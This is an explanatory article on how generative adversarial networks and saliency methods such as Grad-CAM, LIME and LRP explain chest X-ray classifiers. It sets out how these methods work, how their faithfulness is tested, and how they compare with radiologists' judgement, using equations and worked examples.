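# Visual explanations of medical predictions made with generative adversarial networks: how they work, whether they are faithful, and how clinicians judge them

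## What is a GAN, and what does it mean to explain a medical prediction with pictures?

A medical image classifier is a computer model that takes a scan and returns a probability for each of a set of diagnoses. Such models can be very accurate, but they give no reasons for these probabilities. A visual explanation is an attempt to show the reasons in a picture. Some of these pictures are made with generative adversarial networks (GANs), which are models that learn to produce realistic images. A GAN can redraw a patient's scan until the classifier's decision changes, so that the reader can see what had to change in the scan.

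Singla, Eslami and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining the black-box smoothly*, show this with a chest X-ray that their classifier labelled positive for pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid between the membranes around the lungs. On an upright film, the fluid settles low in the chest, where it fills in the sharp corner between the diaphragm and the chest wall (the costophrenic angle) and forms a curved upper edge, the meniscus. Their GAN generated a second version of the X-ray in which the meniscus is gone but most of the picture is unchanged, and the classifier labelled this version free of effusion. Subtracting one image from the other gives a map with most of its signal in the lower lung, where a radiologist would look for fluid.

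The classifier here is a DenseNet-121, a standard neural network for images. It takes an X-ray shrunk to 256 by 256 pixels, passes the pixel values through many layers of weighted sums, and produces a score for each of 14 findings, including effusion, enlarged heart, pneumonia and fracture. A function, typically $1/(1+e^{-s})$, turns each score $s$ into a probability between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights until the probabilities fit the labels on about 198,000 images from 51,000 patients. The classifier can learn to rely on anything that improves the fit, whether that is the fluid itself or the drain a doctor put in to remove it. On patients held out of training, Singla and colleagues report an area under the curve of 0.95 for effusion, which means that if one X-ray with effusion and one without are picked at random, the classifier gives the higher probability to the one with effusion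 about 95 times in 100. This measures how well the classifier ranks images, but explanations are needed to show what in the images it responds to.

### How a GAN learns

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the method. It trains two networks against each other. The generator $G$ takes a list of random numbers $z$ and turns it into an image $G(z)$. The discriminator $D$ takes an image $x$ and returns $D(x)$, the probability that the image is a real one from the training data. Their analogy was a team of counterfeiters and the police, each improving because the other does. Both networks train on the same quantity, which one pushes up and the other pushes down:

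$$\min_G \max_D V(D,G) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average. The first term averages over real images. The logarithm of a probability is zero when the probability is 1 and negative otherwise, so this term is highest when the discriminator assigns every real image a probability of 1 of being real. The second term averages over random lists $z$, and $1 - D(G(z))$ is the probability the discriminator assigns to a generated image being fake. This term is highest when that probability is 1 for every generated image. Training adjusts the discriminator's weights to raise the sum of the two terms. The generator affects only the second term, and training adjusts its weights to lower that term, which means making images that the discriminator rates as likely to be real.

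In practice the two networks take turns training. Goodfellow and colleagues used one discriminator step for each generator step, while Singla and colleagues used five. Early in training, the fakes are so bad that the discriminator rejects them with near certainty. The second term then hardly responds to small changes in the generator, and learning stalls. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore had the generator maximise $\log D(G(z))$ instead, which has the same end point but gives a stronger signal at the start.

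For a fixed generator, the best possible discriminator is

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_g(x)},$$

where $p_{\text{data}}(x)$ and $p_g(x)$ are how likely the image is among real and generated images. If the generator matches the real images exactly, this equals ½ everywhere and the discriminator can only guess. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that this is the unique optimum, for networks of unlimited capacity. Real networks come with no such guarantee, and one way they fail is mode collapse: the generator turns many different lists into the same image and variety is lost. For holiday snaps that would be a nuisance. In medicine the unusual anatomy and the odd device are often what matters about the patient, and they are what a generator is most likely to drop.

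A plain GAN trained on chest X-rays learns only what chest X-rays look like, because its training objective includes no diagnosis or classifier. To turn it into an explainer (a separate model that produces explanations of the classifier's predictions), researchers have to connect it to the classifier, usually by adding a term to the training objective.

### Latent space and the encoder

A generator makes each image from a list of numbers, and the possible lists form its latent space. Each point in this space produces an image, and nearby points tend to produce similar images. Goodfellow and colleagues moved in a straight line between two points and saw one handwritten digit gradually turn into another. Medical researchers hope that moving in some direction through the space will gradually add or remove signs of disease in an image.

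A plain GAN only turns numbers into images, but a hospital starts with an image, so it also needs an encoder, a network that maps a real scan to its place in the latent space. In *Using StyleGAN for Visual Interpretability of Deep Learning Models on Medical Images*, Schutte, Moindrot and colleagues (2021) used StyleGAN2, a later GAN design, with a latent space of 512 numbers. They generated images from known lists of numbers and trained the encoder $E$ to recover the lists. They then ran the classifier on the generated images and fitted a logistic regression to find the direction $\alpha$ in latent space along which its prediction rises. The encoder maps a new scan $x$ to $w = E(x)$, and the generator redraws the scan as $G(w + \lambda\alpha)$, with a higher or lower prediction depending on the number $\lambda$. On knee X-rays graded for osteoarthritis, moving along $\alpha$ narrowed the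 joint space and grew bony spurs, both textbook signs of the disease.

Singla and colleagues train the encoder $E$ and generator $G$ together. Their redrawn image is $G(E(x), c)$, where $x$ is the original image and $c$ is the probability the classifier should return for the redrawn one. Raising $c$ from 0 to 1 gives a series of X-rays that runs from clear to diseased.

The encoder is also a weak point, because the reconstruction $G(E(x))$ never exactly matches $x$. Schutte and colleagues reconstructed knee images well but microscope images of lymph-node tissue, which vary more, imperfectly. They suspected that the generator does not produce types of image that are rare in its training set. Details the encoder loses then appear as changes unrelated to the diagnosis.

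### Roles of a GAN in medical prediction

In the uses described so far, the GAN explains a separate classifier, but a GAN can also make the prediction itself. A GAN trained only on healthy scans can draw a healthy version of a patient's scan, and the places where the two differ are marked as suspected disease. A GAN can also draw the scan that a patient is likely to have years later. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) lists tumour growth and the progress of neurodegenerative disease among the things that generative models simulate. In these cases the image is the prediction, so it can be right or wrong about the patient, but there is no other model for it to be faithful to.

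A GAN can also generate synthetic images for training another model when real ones are scarce. These images may well improve that model, but they don't explain its decisions. The two uses are easy to confuse because the same generator can be used for both.

Diffusion models are newer image generators that start from noise and remove it step by step. Wang and colleagues rate GANs as faster at producing images, but diffusion models as more stable to train and more varied in their output. Most GAN explainers date from 2018 to 2024, but work on them continues. *Seeing What Shouldn't Be There* (2026), for example, proposes another GAN for counterfactual explanations of medical images.

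### Saliency maps, counterfactual images and difference maps

A saliency map, the usual form of explanation in medical imaging, is a heatmap over the input image that marks the regions credited with the classifier's decision. Most versions are calculated from the classifier's internals. The map shows little more than location. Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023), in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, describe this as the "where" without the "what", since a reader can't tell from a highlighted region whether texture, shape or size mattered. Singla and colleagues point out that the same region can also be highlighted for different diseases.

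A counterfactual image is an altered version of the input image that the classifier $C$ assigns to a different class. *CheXplaining in Style* (Atad, Dmytrenko and colleagues, 2022) defines the task formally as finding, for an image $x$ with $C(x) = y$, an image $\tilde{x}$ as close as possible to $x$ such that $C(\tilde{x}) = \tilde{y}$, with $\tilde{y} \neq y$. The closeness requirement matters because any X-ray from another patient that was classified as negative would also meet the condition of a different class, but it would not explain why this patient's X-ray was classified as positive.

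"Counterfactual image" has another sense, which causes some confusion. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (Xing, Rasal and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for an image of how a person would have looked under a different scenario, say without the disease. This sense concerns the patient's body and doesn't require a classifier, so an image can be good in this sense and still leave a classifier's decision unchanged. Below, the term means an image made to change the classifier's decision.

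A difference map is the pixel-by-pixel difference between two images, usually the input and its counterfactual. It looks much like a saliency map but is computed from a changed image. Singla and colleagues subtract two generated images, at $c = 0$ and $c = 1$. Much of what the encoder lost is missing from both, so it cancels out.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation can be good in two ways, which people often confuse. Faithfulness is how accurately it shows what the model uses, and plausibility is how right it looks to a human expert. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued for keeping the two separate in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. They wrote about language models, but the distinction applies equally to images.

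*Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the US Food and Drug Administration, describes a classifier that separates sick from healthy patients by the patient information in the background of the image. A heatmap that highlights this text is medically implausible, but it is faithful because it shows what the classifier used. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) report a similar case with COVID-19 in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. Saliency maps for their classifiers often highlighted the laterality markers, which distinguish left from right on an X-ray. Radiologists don't diagnose COVID-19 from these markers, but the markers' style differed between the positive and negative datasets, so a network could use them to predict the label, and the maps were probably faithful. A feature that predicts the label in the training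 data without being a sign of the disease is called a shortcut.

An explanation can also be plausible but unfaithful, which is harder to spot. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) warns that a heatmap may line up with a breast lesion because of the image's structure or preprocessing, even though the model relied on something else. Jacovi and Goldberg thought this may be the worst case, since the user has no reason to doubt the explanation. They also argued that experts cannot judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, because if they already knew how the model worked they would not need one. Doctors' approval of an explanation therefore measures its plausibility. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) compared three explanation methods at three sites and found that an explanation's anatomical plausibility did not indicate whether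 the decision was correct.

GAN explainers run this risk by design, because the discriminator rewards images that look real. Checking that the classifier changes its decision gives some protection. The share of counterfactual images that pass this check is called validity. Singla and colleagues report a validity of 0.97 for effusion, counting an image as valid only if it moved the probability by more than 0.8. But a redrawn image usually differs from the original in several ways, and the check doesn't show which of them changed the decision. When Atad and colleagues redrew healthy chest X-rays so that the classifier would predict an enlarged heart, one of the new images gained a pacemaker. They took this as an association that the classifier had learned, but the generator may have learned that pacemakers and large hearts occur together, and drawn both. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals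 using Causal Explanations* (2026) describes the general problem as one black box explaining another. Erasing only the pacemaker and running the classifier again would be one way to test whether the classifier relies on it.

### Who wants an explanation

How much this matters depends on who is using the explanation. A developer auditing a model wants to find shortcuts before the model is used on patients, and can act on them, for instance by collecting more training data. Developers care mostly about faithfulness, so an ugly image is good enough if it is close to the original and the classifier gives it the intended label. An audit can also suggest that a model is working as it should. In *Explaining 3D Computed Tomography Classifiers with Counterfactuals* (2025), redrawing CT scans to lower the prediction of effusion shrank the bright regions of fluid at the edge of the lung, which was taken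 as evidence that the classifier was using the right feature.

A clinician has one patient and cannot retrain the model. As Lago and colleagues put it, the choice is to use the output or not. The experiment in *The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays* (2023) was built around that choice. Two radiologists saw 240 predictions, each explained once with heatmaps and once with an animated counterfactual, and rated how confident they were that the model was correct. The images came from an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it, rather than from a GAN. Clinicians also need identity preservation, meaning that the altered image still looks like the same patient. If a pacemaker vanishes between two frames, the reader may reasonably doubt that both show the same person.

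Researchers, by contrast, hope that the classifier has found a sign of disease that medicine has missed. Lang and colleagues used a GAN explainer on eight prediction tasks with photographs of the eye, images of the retina and chest X-rays. Some of the features it showed were familiar, such as an enlarged heart. Others seemed new, including differences in the retina between people who reported their sex as male or female. Some were misleading, since eye make-up was associated with a prediction of low haemoglobin, and underexposed X-rays with a prediction of abnormality. Judging features by their plausibility works poorly here, because a real discovery may at first look as strange as an artefact. Lang and colleagues had a panel of clinicians, engineers and social scientists review the images, and treated the results as hypotheses for further study.

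## What does a saliency map show, and how far can it be trusted?

A saliency map gives each part of an image a number and shows the numbers as colours. Researchers compute these numbers in many ways. Grad-CAM is among the most common methods in medical imaging, and LIME and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) work on quite different principles.

### Grad-CAM step by step

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) describes a method designed for convolutional networks, which include DenseNet-121. These networks pass an image through layers of small filters. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that are high where the filter's pattern occurs in the image. Filters in the last convolutional layer respond to larger structures, such as parts of objects, and their feature maps still show roughly where those structures are. Grad-CAM combines these maps into one heatmap.

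It starts by working out how much each feature map matters for a class $c$. Let $y^c$ be the score for that class before it becomes a probability, $A^k_{ij}$ the value of feature map $k$ in row $i$ and column $j$, and $Z$ the number of cells in the grid. The gradient $\partial y^c / \partial A^k_{ij}$ is the rate at which the score rises as that one value rises. Averaging it over the grid gives the weight of the feature map:

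$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

The heatmap is the weighted sum of the feature maps, with negative values set to zero (the function ReLU does this):

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\right)$$

Take two feature maps of four cells each, with weights 0.6 and −0.2:

$$0.6\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix} - 0.2\begin{pmatrix}0&3\\0&0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.6&-0.6\\0&1.2\end{pmatrix} \;\rightarrow\; \begin{pmatrix}0.6&0\\0&1.2\end{pmatrix}$$

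The bottom right cell gets the strongest colour, and the top left cell gets a colour half as strong. The top right cell held evidence against the diagnosis, but on the finished map it looks the same as the bottom left cell, which held no evidence either way. Selvaraju and colleagues dropped the negative values because they wanted to show the regions that raise the score, and their maps located objects less well when they kept those values. A doctor with a doubtful case might well want to see the evidence against the diagnosis.

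Software then stretches the small grid to the size of the scan, which makes Grad-CAM maps look blurry. The grid was 14 by 14 in the networks Selvaraju and colleagues describe. DenseNet-121 shrinks an image 32-fold in each dimension, so the 256-pixel X-rays of Singla and colleagues become an 8 by 8 grid. Each cell then covers 4 cm or more across on a standard chest film, and the costophrenic angle, the base of the lung and the tip of a drain can all fall in the same cell. Each cell's value also depends on a much wider area of the image than the patch it covers, because every layer mixes in information from neighbouring positions.

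DenseNet-121 averages each feature map over the grid and computes the score as a weighted sum of these averages. The Grad-CAM weights therefore match the network's final weights, apart from a constant factor, and the score is the average of the heatmap before ReLU, plus a constant. In the example, that average is $(0.6 - 0.6 + 0 + 1.2)/4 = 0.3$. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* concludes that for such networks the map is a rearrangement of the score, and so is not independent evidence about the decision.

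### LIME and layer-wise relevance propagation

LIME needs no access to the inside of the classifier. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, divide the image into patches of similar pixels, grey out random selections of patches and record the classifier's probability for each altered image. They then fit a simple linear model $g$, with one weight per patch, by minimising

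$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2$$

Here $f(z)$ is the classifier's probability for the altered image $z$, $z'$ lists which patches are still visible, and $\pi_x(z)$ gives more weight to altered images that are closer to the original $x$. The patches with the largest positive weights are the explanation. LIME uses 50 patches and 1,000 altered images by default. The greyed-out images are unlike the classifier's training data, so its output for them may be odd. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) therefore uses a generative model to fill each gap with realistic content, which makes LIME similar to building a counterfactual image patch by patch.

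LRP, which Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, works backwards from the score. It treats the score as a quantity to share out. Each unit in the network passes its share down to the units that fed it, in proportion to what they contributed. If a unit with a share of 1 received 3 from one unit and 1 from another, they get 0.75 and 0.25. Repeating this layer by layer gives every pixel a share. One common form of the rule is

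$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j} + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\bigl(\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}\bigr)}\,R_j$$

where $z_{ij}$ is the contribution of unit $i$ to unit $j$ in the next layer, $R$ is a unit's share and $\varepsilon$ keeps the division stable when the sum is near zero. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* applied LRP to microscope images of tissue, with pixels that favour the diagnosis in red and pixels that contradict it in blue. LRP thus keeps the negative evidence that Grad-CAM throws away, and its maps are much finer.

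### Scrambling the classifier's weights

Researchers have no correct saliency map for a real classifier to compare against, but they can check whether a map behaves as a faithful one should. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a network's weights, which hold everything it has learned, with random numbers. They worked layer by layer from the output to the input and recomputed the map after each step. A map that stays the same throughout cannot depend on what the network learned.

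Grad-CAM changed, and so did the plain gradient, a map of how strongly the score reacts to each pixel. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, did not change for any network or dataset tested. Neither did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies guided backpropagation by Grad-CAM. The maps from these last two methods looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that involves no training. On a chest X-ray, an edge detector would trace the ribs, heart border and diaphragm, and many readers would find that convincing.

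Other methods gave mixed results. Integrated gradients sums the gradient along a path from a blank image to the real one. Its maps still showed the outline of a bird after Adebayo and colleagues had scrambled several blocks of the network, although the pattern of positive and negative values broke down almost at once. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) reports that the bird's outline also persists in LRP maps. Such methods can pass or fail depending on whether the maps are compared by eye or by correlating their signed values. Even Grad-CAM's pass depends on the measure used. Under structural similarity (SSIM), which measures how alike two images look, its maps stayed about as close to the originals as those of guided backpropagation.

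The test's result also depends on the images used. When a picture has one object on an empty background, there is little else for any map to highlight. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label, and found that guided backpropagation passed as well as the plain gradient did. Failing the original test is therefore weaker evidence against a method than it first appeared. A method can also pass because its maps change with the weights, even if they misstate what the classifier uses, so passing is only weak evidence in its favour.

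### Deleting the highlighted pixels

The deletion curve tests a map against the classifier's behaviour. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, remove an image's pixels in order, starting with those the map ranks highest, and plot the classifier's probability against the fraction removed. If the map is faithful, the probability should drop sharply early on, leaving a small area under the curve. An insertion curve starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the highest-ranked pixels first, so the probability should rise quickly if the map is faithful.

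One can't remove a pixel without putting something in its place, and the replacement may mislead the classifier. Petsiuk and colleagues note that the classifier may mistake an oval region revealed on a plain canvas for a balloon. On an X-ray, where air is dark, a black patch could look like air outside the lung.

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* measured how much the replacement matters, using a classifier that sorts breast MRI scans into no lesion, benign and malignant. When black patches replaced the deleted regions, Grad-CAM's order gave an area of 0.347 and a random order 0.355, so Grad-CAM seemed hardly better than chance. The researchers then used attention masking, which excludes a patch from the network's computation without painting over it. With the same classifier and Grad-CAM maps, the areas were now 0.336 for Grad-CAM and 0.512 for the random order. Black patches probably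 disturbed the classifier so badly that it hardly mattered where they went. Attention masking is clearly the better test, but it works only for transformers, which process an image as a set of patches, and not for convolutional networks like DenseNet-121. The classifier's accuracy was also only 0.57 on 116 test scans.

### Comparing maps with radiologists' outlines

Most medical evaluations instead measure plausibility, by checking whether the highlighted area falls inside an outline that a radiologist drew around the disease. If a classifier detects a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) from the chest tube used to treat it, a faithful map will score lower, since much of the tube may lie outside the outline.

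Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) raise this chest-tube problem in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*. They tested eight saliency methods on two public sets of chest X-rays, 10,675 images for pneumothorax and 14,863 for pneumonia. To score how well each map located the disease, they treated it as a pixel-by-pixel guess at the diseased area and computed the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect guess. They compared the maps with a network trained specifically to locate the disease, and with the average of all the outlines in the training and validation data, which is the same whatever the patient's X-ray shows.

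| | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst saliency method (smoothed integrated gradients) | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Average outline | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Best saliency method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

Only XRAI, which builds its map from whole regions, beat the average outline, so its maps were the most plausible. But it failed the scrambling test on both datasets, which puts it among the methods with the weakest evidence of being faithful. Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM passed that test on both datasets, but none of them beat the average outline on either.

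Guided backpropagation passed the test by Arun and colleagues, which contradicts the finding of Adebayo and colleagues. The threshold may explain the difference. Arun and colleagues passed a method if its map from the scrambled network resembled the original map no more than the maps of two randomly chosen X-rays resemble each other. Chest X-rays look rather alike, so this standard may be easy to meet.

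They also trained the same network twice on the pneumothorax data and compared the maps. The SSIM between the two runs (1 for identical images) was 0.643 for XRAI and 0.176 for SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image. The outputs of two networks trained to locate the disease had an SSIM of 0.976. Low agreement makes it harder to read a map as information about the patient, but it doesn't prove that the map is unfaithful, because the two classifiers may have learned to use different features.

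In 2022, Adriel Saporta, Pranav Rajpurkar, Matthew Lungren and colleagues made a broader comparison between saliency maps and the judgement of human experts. According to Harvard Medical School's *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform*, they tested seven saliency methods on ten conditions commonly diagnosed on X-ray, including lung lesions, effusion and fluid in the lungs (edema). Ridley, in *Solving the 'black box'*, reports that all seven consistently did worse than radiologists, and that the researchers did not consider the maps reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions. The experts' outlines, released as the CheXlocalize dataset, have become a standard benchmark. *MedicalPatchNet*, for example, uses them to compare Grad-CAM and two of its variants with a classifier that is interpretable by design.

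Newer evaluations still find that saliency maps often miss the lesion. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images* (2025), a radiologist judged 150 Grad-CAM maps of three-dimensional scans without knowing which model had produced them. Of these, 37 highlighted a slice that contained the lesion, and none highlighted the lesion's core.

*Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* repeated the comparison with radiologists in November 2026. The hottest point of a DenseNet-121's Grad-CAM map fell inside the outline for 57.5% of findings, compared with 88.8% for the point radiologists chose. The rate ranged from 96.4% for enlarged hearts at the hospital where the classifier was trained to 5.3% for thickening of the pleura (the membrane around the lung) in Hanoi.

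The researchers also tested whether a map can warn of a mistake. Between 47% and 66% of the findings that the two classifiers reported were false alarms, depending on the classifier and site. For each finding, the researchers computed how strongly the heat was concentrated on the chest, then checked whether correct findings scored higher than false alarms. At the training hospital, they did so 48% of the time for DenseNet-121, slightly worse than chance, compared with 65% when findings were scored by the classifier's own confidence. In Hanoi the maps did better, at 62%, but still worse than confidence, at 69%. Keeping only the more confident half of the findings there cut the share of false alarms from 56.6% to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the most concentrated maps cut it to 50.3%. All these maps came from classifiers whose Grad-CAM maps had passed the scrambling test. Heat on the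 chest as a whole is a crude score, and a radiologist could notice more in the map, but a safety check should still do better than chance at the training hospital.

Some evidence does support trusting saliency maps. *Attention Without Grounding* (2026) ran two location tests and one occlusion test on them. The occlusion test covers each square of a 16 by 16 grid in turn and measures the effect on the output. Every vision-language model tested (a model that takes images and text together) failed at least one test, but ordinary chest X-ray classifiers passed all three. The occlusion result supports maps of such classifiers, while the two location tests measure only plausibility.

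### Classifiers trained on GAN-made images

Developers who train a classifier partly on GAN-made scans sometimes present Grad-CAM maps to show that it responds to the right region. But the GAN can leave traces in those scans. Generators build an image by repeatedly enlarging a small grid, which can leave a faint repeating pattern across the whole image, and they tend to smear lettering and tubes. If most of the synthetic images are positive cases, as they will be when the GAN is used to add examples of a rare class, these traces predict the label. The classifier can then learn to detect the traces as a shortcut, even though real patients' scans don't contain them.

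Grad-CAM can reveal a trace that is confined to one area away from the disease. The laterality markers in DeGrave, Janizek and Lee's COVID-19 X-rays were a shortcut of this kind, although no GAN was involved. A smeared marker in synthetic X-rays could show up the same way if someone runs Grad-CAM on the synthetic images, not just the real ones.

A pattern spread over the whole image is another matter. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as retro, which LIME cannot explain because no patch is responsible. Grad-CAM has this problem too, and the usual way of displaying the maps makes it worse. Suppose one feature map responds to the GAN's texture with a value of 5 in all four cells, and another responds to a real lesion with a value of 1 in the bottom right cell. With a weight of 0.6 for both, the heatmap is

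$$\begin{pmatrix}3&3\\3&3.6\end{pmatrix}$$

In a network like DenseNet-121, the texture supplies about 95% of the score here. But software commonly rescales each map to make its lowest value blank and its highest red, so the reader sees a single red spot on the lesion.

The same spot would appear if the GAN generated lesions with an unnaturally smooth texture and the classifier had learned to detect the smoothness. Maps of real patients' scans would not reveal either problem, because real scans don't contain the trace. A better check is to compare how often the classifier detects the disease in new real and synthetic positive images. A much higher detection rate on the synthetic images would be a warning. Developers could also add equal numbers of synthetic images to both classes, so that a trace alone no longer predicts the label.

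### When several diagnoses affect the same region

A saliency map helps to decide between two explanations for a prediction only if it would highlight different places under each. Singla and colleagues point out that diseases can overlap in where they appear, and the base of the lung is a good example. Effusion, pneumonia and collapse of part of the lung (atelectasis) can all appear there, and the drain for an effusion often ends there too. If a developer thinks an effusion classifier is equally likely to be responding to the fluid or to the drain, the map would almost certainly highlight the lower lung in either case, so seeing that area highlighted leaves the odds at one to one.

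The same problem arises with an enlarged heart. Grad-CAM almost always hit the right place for this finding at the training hospital, but radiologists diagnose it from the width of the heart relative to the chest. A map that highlights the heart could come from a classifier that responds to this width, but it could just as well come from one that responds to a pacemaker lead or to the wires left by open-heart surgery.

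## How is a GAN trained to redraw an image until the classifier's decision changes?

No patient can supply two X-rays of the same chest, taken on the same day, one with a disease and one without, so a generator cannot learn to add or remove the disease directly from such pairs. Researchers therefore started from a method that learns from two unmatched collections of images, and then connected it to the classifier.

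### CycleGAN

*Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks* (Zhu, Park and colleagues, 2017) introduced this method, CycleGAN. In one example, it learned to turn horses into zebras from 939 pictures of horses and 1,177 of zebras, with no horse matched to any zebra. For chest X-rays, the two collections could be healthy images $X$ and images with pneumonia $Y$. A generator $G$ redraws healthy X-rays as diseased, and a second generator $F$ redraws diseased X-rays as healthy. Each generator has its own discriminator. $D_Y$ learns to distinguish the output of $G$ from real pneumonia X-rays, and $D_X$ learns to distinguish the output of $F$ from real healthy ones.

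The discriminators only reward realism. If $G$ turned every healthy X-ray into a convincing pneumonia X-ray of somebody else, $D_Y$ would not penalise it. Zhu and colleagues therefore added the cycle-consistency loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cycle}} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\bigl[\lVert F(G(x)) - x \rVert_1\bigr] + \mathbb{E}_{y}\bigl[\lVert G(F(y)) - y \rVert_1\bigr]$$

Here $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute differences between pixels. An image that goes through both generators should come back almost unchanged, much as a sentence should when it is translated into French and back. If $G$ had replaced the patient with a different one, $F$ could not recover the original. When Zhu and colleagues trained a generator without this loss to turn street photographs into maps of labelled objects, it produced the same map for every photograph.

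The cycle loss still allows $G$ to make any change that $F$ can undo. In one task, the generator often turned Monet's daytime paintings into photographs of sunsets. The equivalent on an X-ray would be a shift in overall brightness. An identity loss reduces such changes by giving $G$ an image that already belongs to $Y$ and penalising any change $G$ makes to it.

CycleGAN worked well for colour and texture but had little success with shape. When trained to turn dogs into cats, it made only minimal changes. This matters for medicine because pneumonia mostly appears as a haze over the lung, while an enlarged heart is a change of shape.

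A larger problem is that CycleGAN's training objective doesn't include the classifier being explained. Suppose the pneumonia X-rays in a training set show haze and, more often than the healthy ones, heart monitor leads. CycleGAN will tend to add both to a healthy X-ray, because both distinguish the two groups. The classifier may respond to the haze, the leads or both, but CycleGAN would produce the same images in each case. The images show how the two groups differ in appearance, and any match with what the classifier uses would be luck.

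### GANterfactual

Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *GANterfactual*, point out that translating between labels would reliably change the decision of a perfect classifier. Even then the images might not explain it, because a perfect classifier can ignore a feature that duplicates another. Their solution was to add a term for the classifier to CycleGAN's objective:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}}(G, D_Y) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}}(F, D_X) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{cycle}} + \mu\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{identity}} + \gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{counter}}$$

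The first two terms are the contests between generators and discriminators. The weights were $\lambda = 10$, $\mu = 1$ and $\gamma = 1$, so keeping the patient recognisable counts heavily. The new term is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{counter}} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Bigl[\bigl\lVert C(G(x)) - (0,1) \bigr\rVert_2^2\Bigr] + \mathbb{E}_{y}\Bigl[\bigl\lVert C(F(y)) - (1,0) \bigr\rVert_2^2\Bigr]$$

Here $C$ returns two probabilities, the first for healthy and the second for pneumonia, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_2^2$ is the sum of the squared differences. When $G$ redraws a healthy X-ray, the target is $(0, 1)$, or certain pneumonia. If the classifier returns $(0.3, 0.7)$ for the redrawn image, the loss is $(0.3-0)^2 + (0.7-1)^2 = 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18$. An image that the classifier still classifies as healthy, at $(0.9, 0.1)$, has a loss of 1.62. An image exactly on the decision boundary, at $(0.5, 0.5)$, has a loss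 of 0.5, so moving it further toward pneumonia still lowers the loss.

The classifier's weights stay fixed during training. The training algorithm works backward through the classifier to calculate how changing each pixel of the redrawn image would affect the loss. It then uses this information to adjust the generator's weights so that the next images bring the classifier's output closer to the target decision. In the example of the monitor leads, this pushes the generator to change whichever feature the classifier responds to.

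To test this, Mertes and colleagues trained a fairly simple classifier and the explainer on the same 10,403 X-rays. The classifier was right on 91.7% of the test images. They chose not to improve it, arguing that an explainer should also explain a model's mistakes. They then redrew all 2,972 test images with GANterfactual and again with a plain CycleGAN, and counted how often the classifier's decision changed.

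| Original label | Test images | Plain CycleGAN | GANterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 1,770 | 34.58% | 99.77% |
| Pneumonia | 1,202 | 42.43% | 87.19% |
| All | 2,972 | 37.75% | 94.68% |

The classifier agreed with the dataset's labels on more than 90% of X-rays, but using a CycleGAN to translate X-rays between those labels changed its decision on little more than a third of them. CycleGAN images would therefore be a poor guide to the decisions of even a reasonably accurate classifier.

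GANterfactual failed on only 4 healthy X-rays but on 154 with pneumonia. This may be because the generator can add pneumonia by laying a haze over lung tissue that stays partly visible, but to remove pneumonia it has to invent the tissue that the haze was hiding. The cycle loss makes this removal harder, because $F$ has to leave enough of a trace for $G$ to put the haze back in the same place. A doctor is likely to want an explanation when the classifier reports a disease, so the harder direction is probably the more important one, and about one in eight of its explanations would fail.

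### Progressive exaggeration

GANterfactual gives one counterfactual image for each X-ray. *Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration* (Singla, Pollack and colleagues, 2019) instead gives the user a "tuning knob" that sets how far the classifier's probability should move. The 2023 chest X-ray study by Singla and colleagues builds on that design. The generator makes each redrawn image $G(E(x), c)$ from the encoder's latent code for the X-ray, $E(x)$, and the requested probability, $c$.

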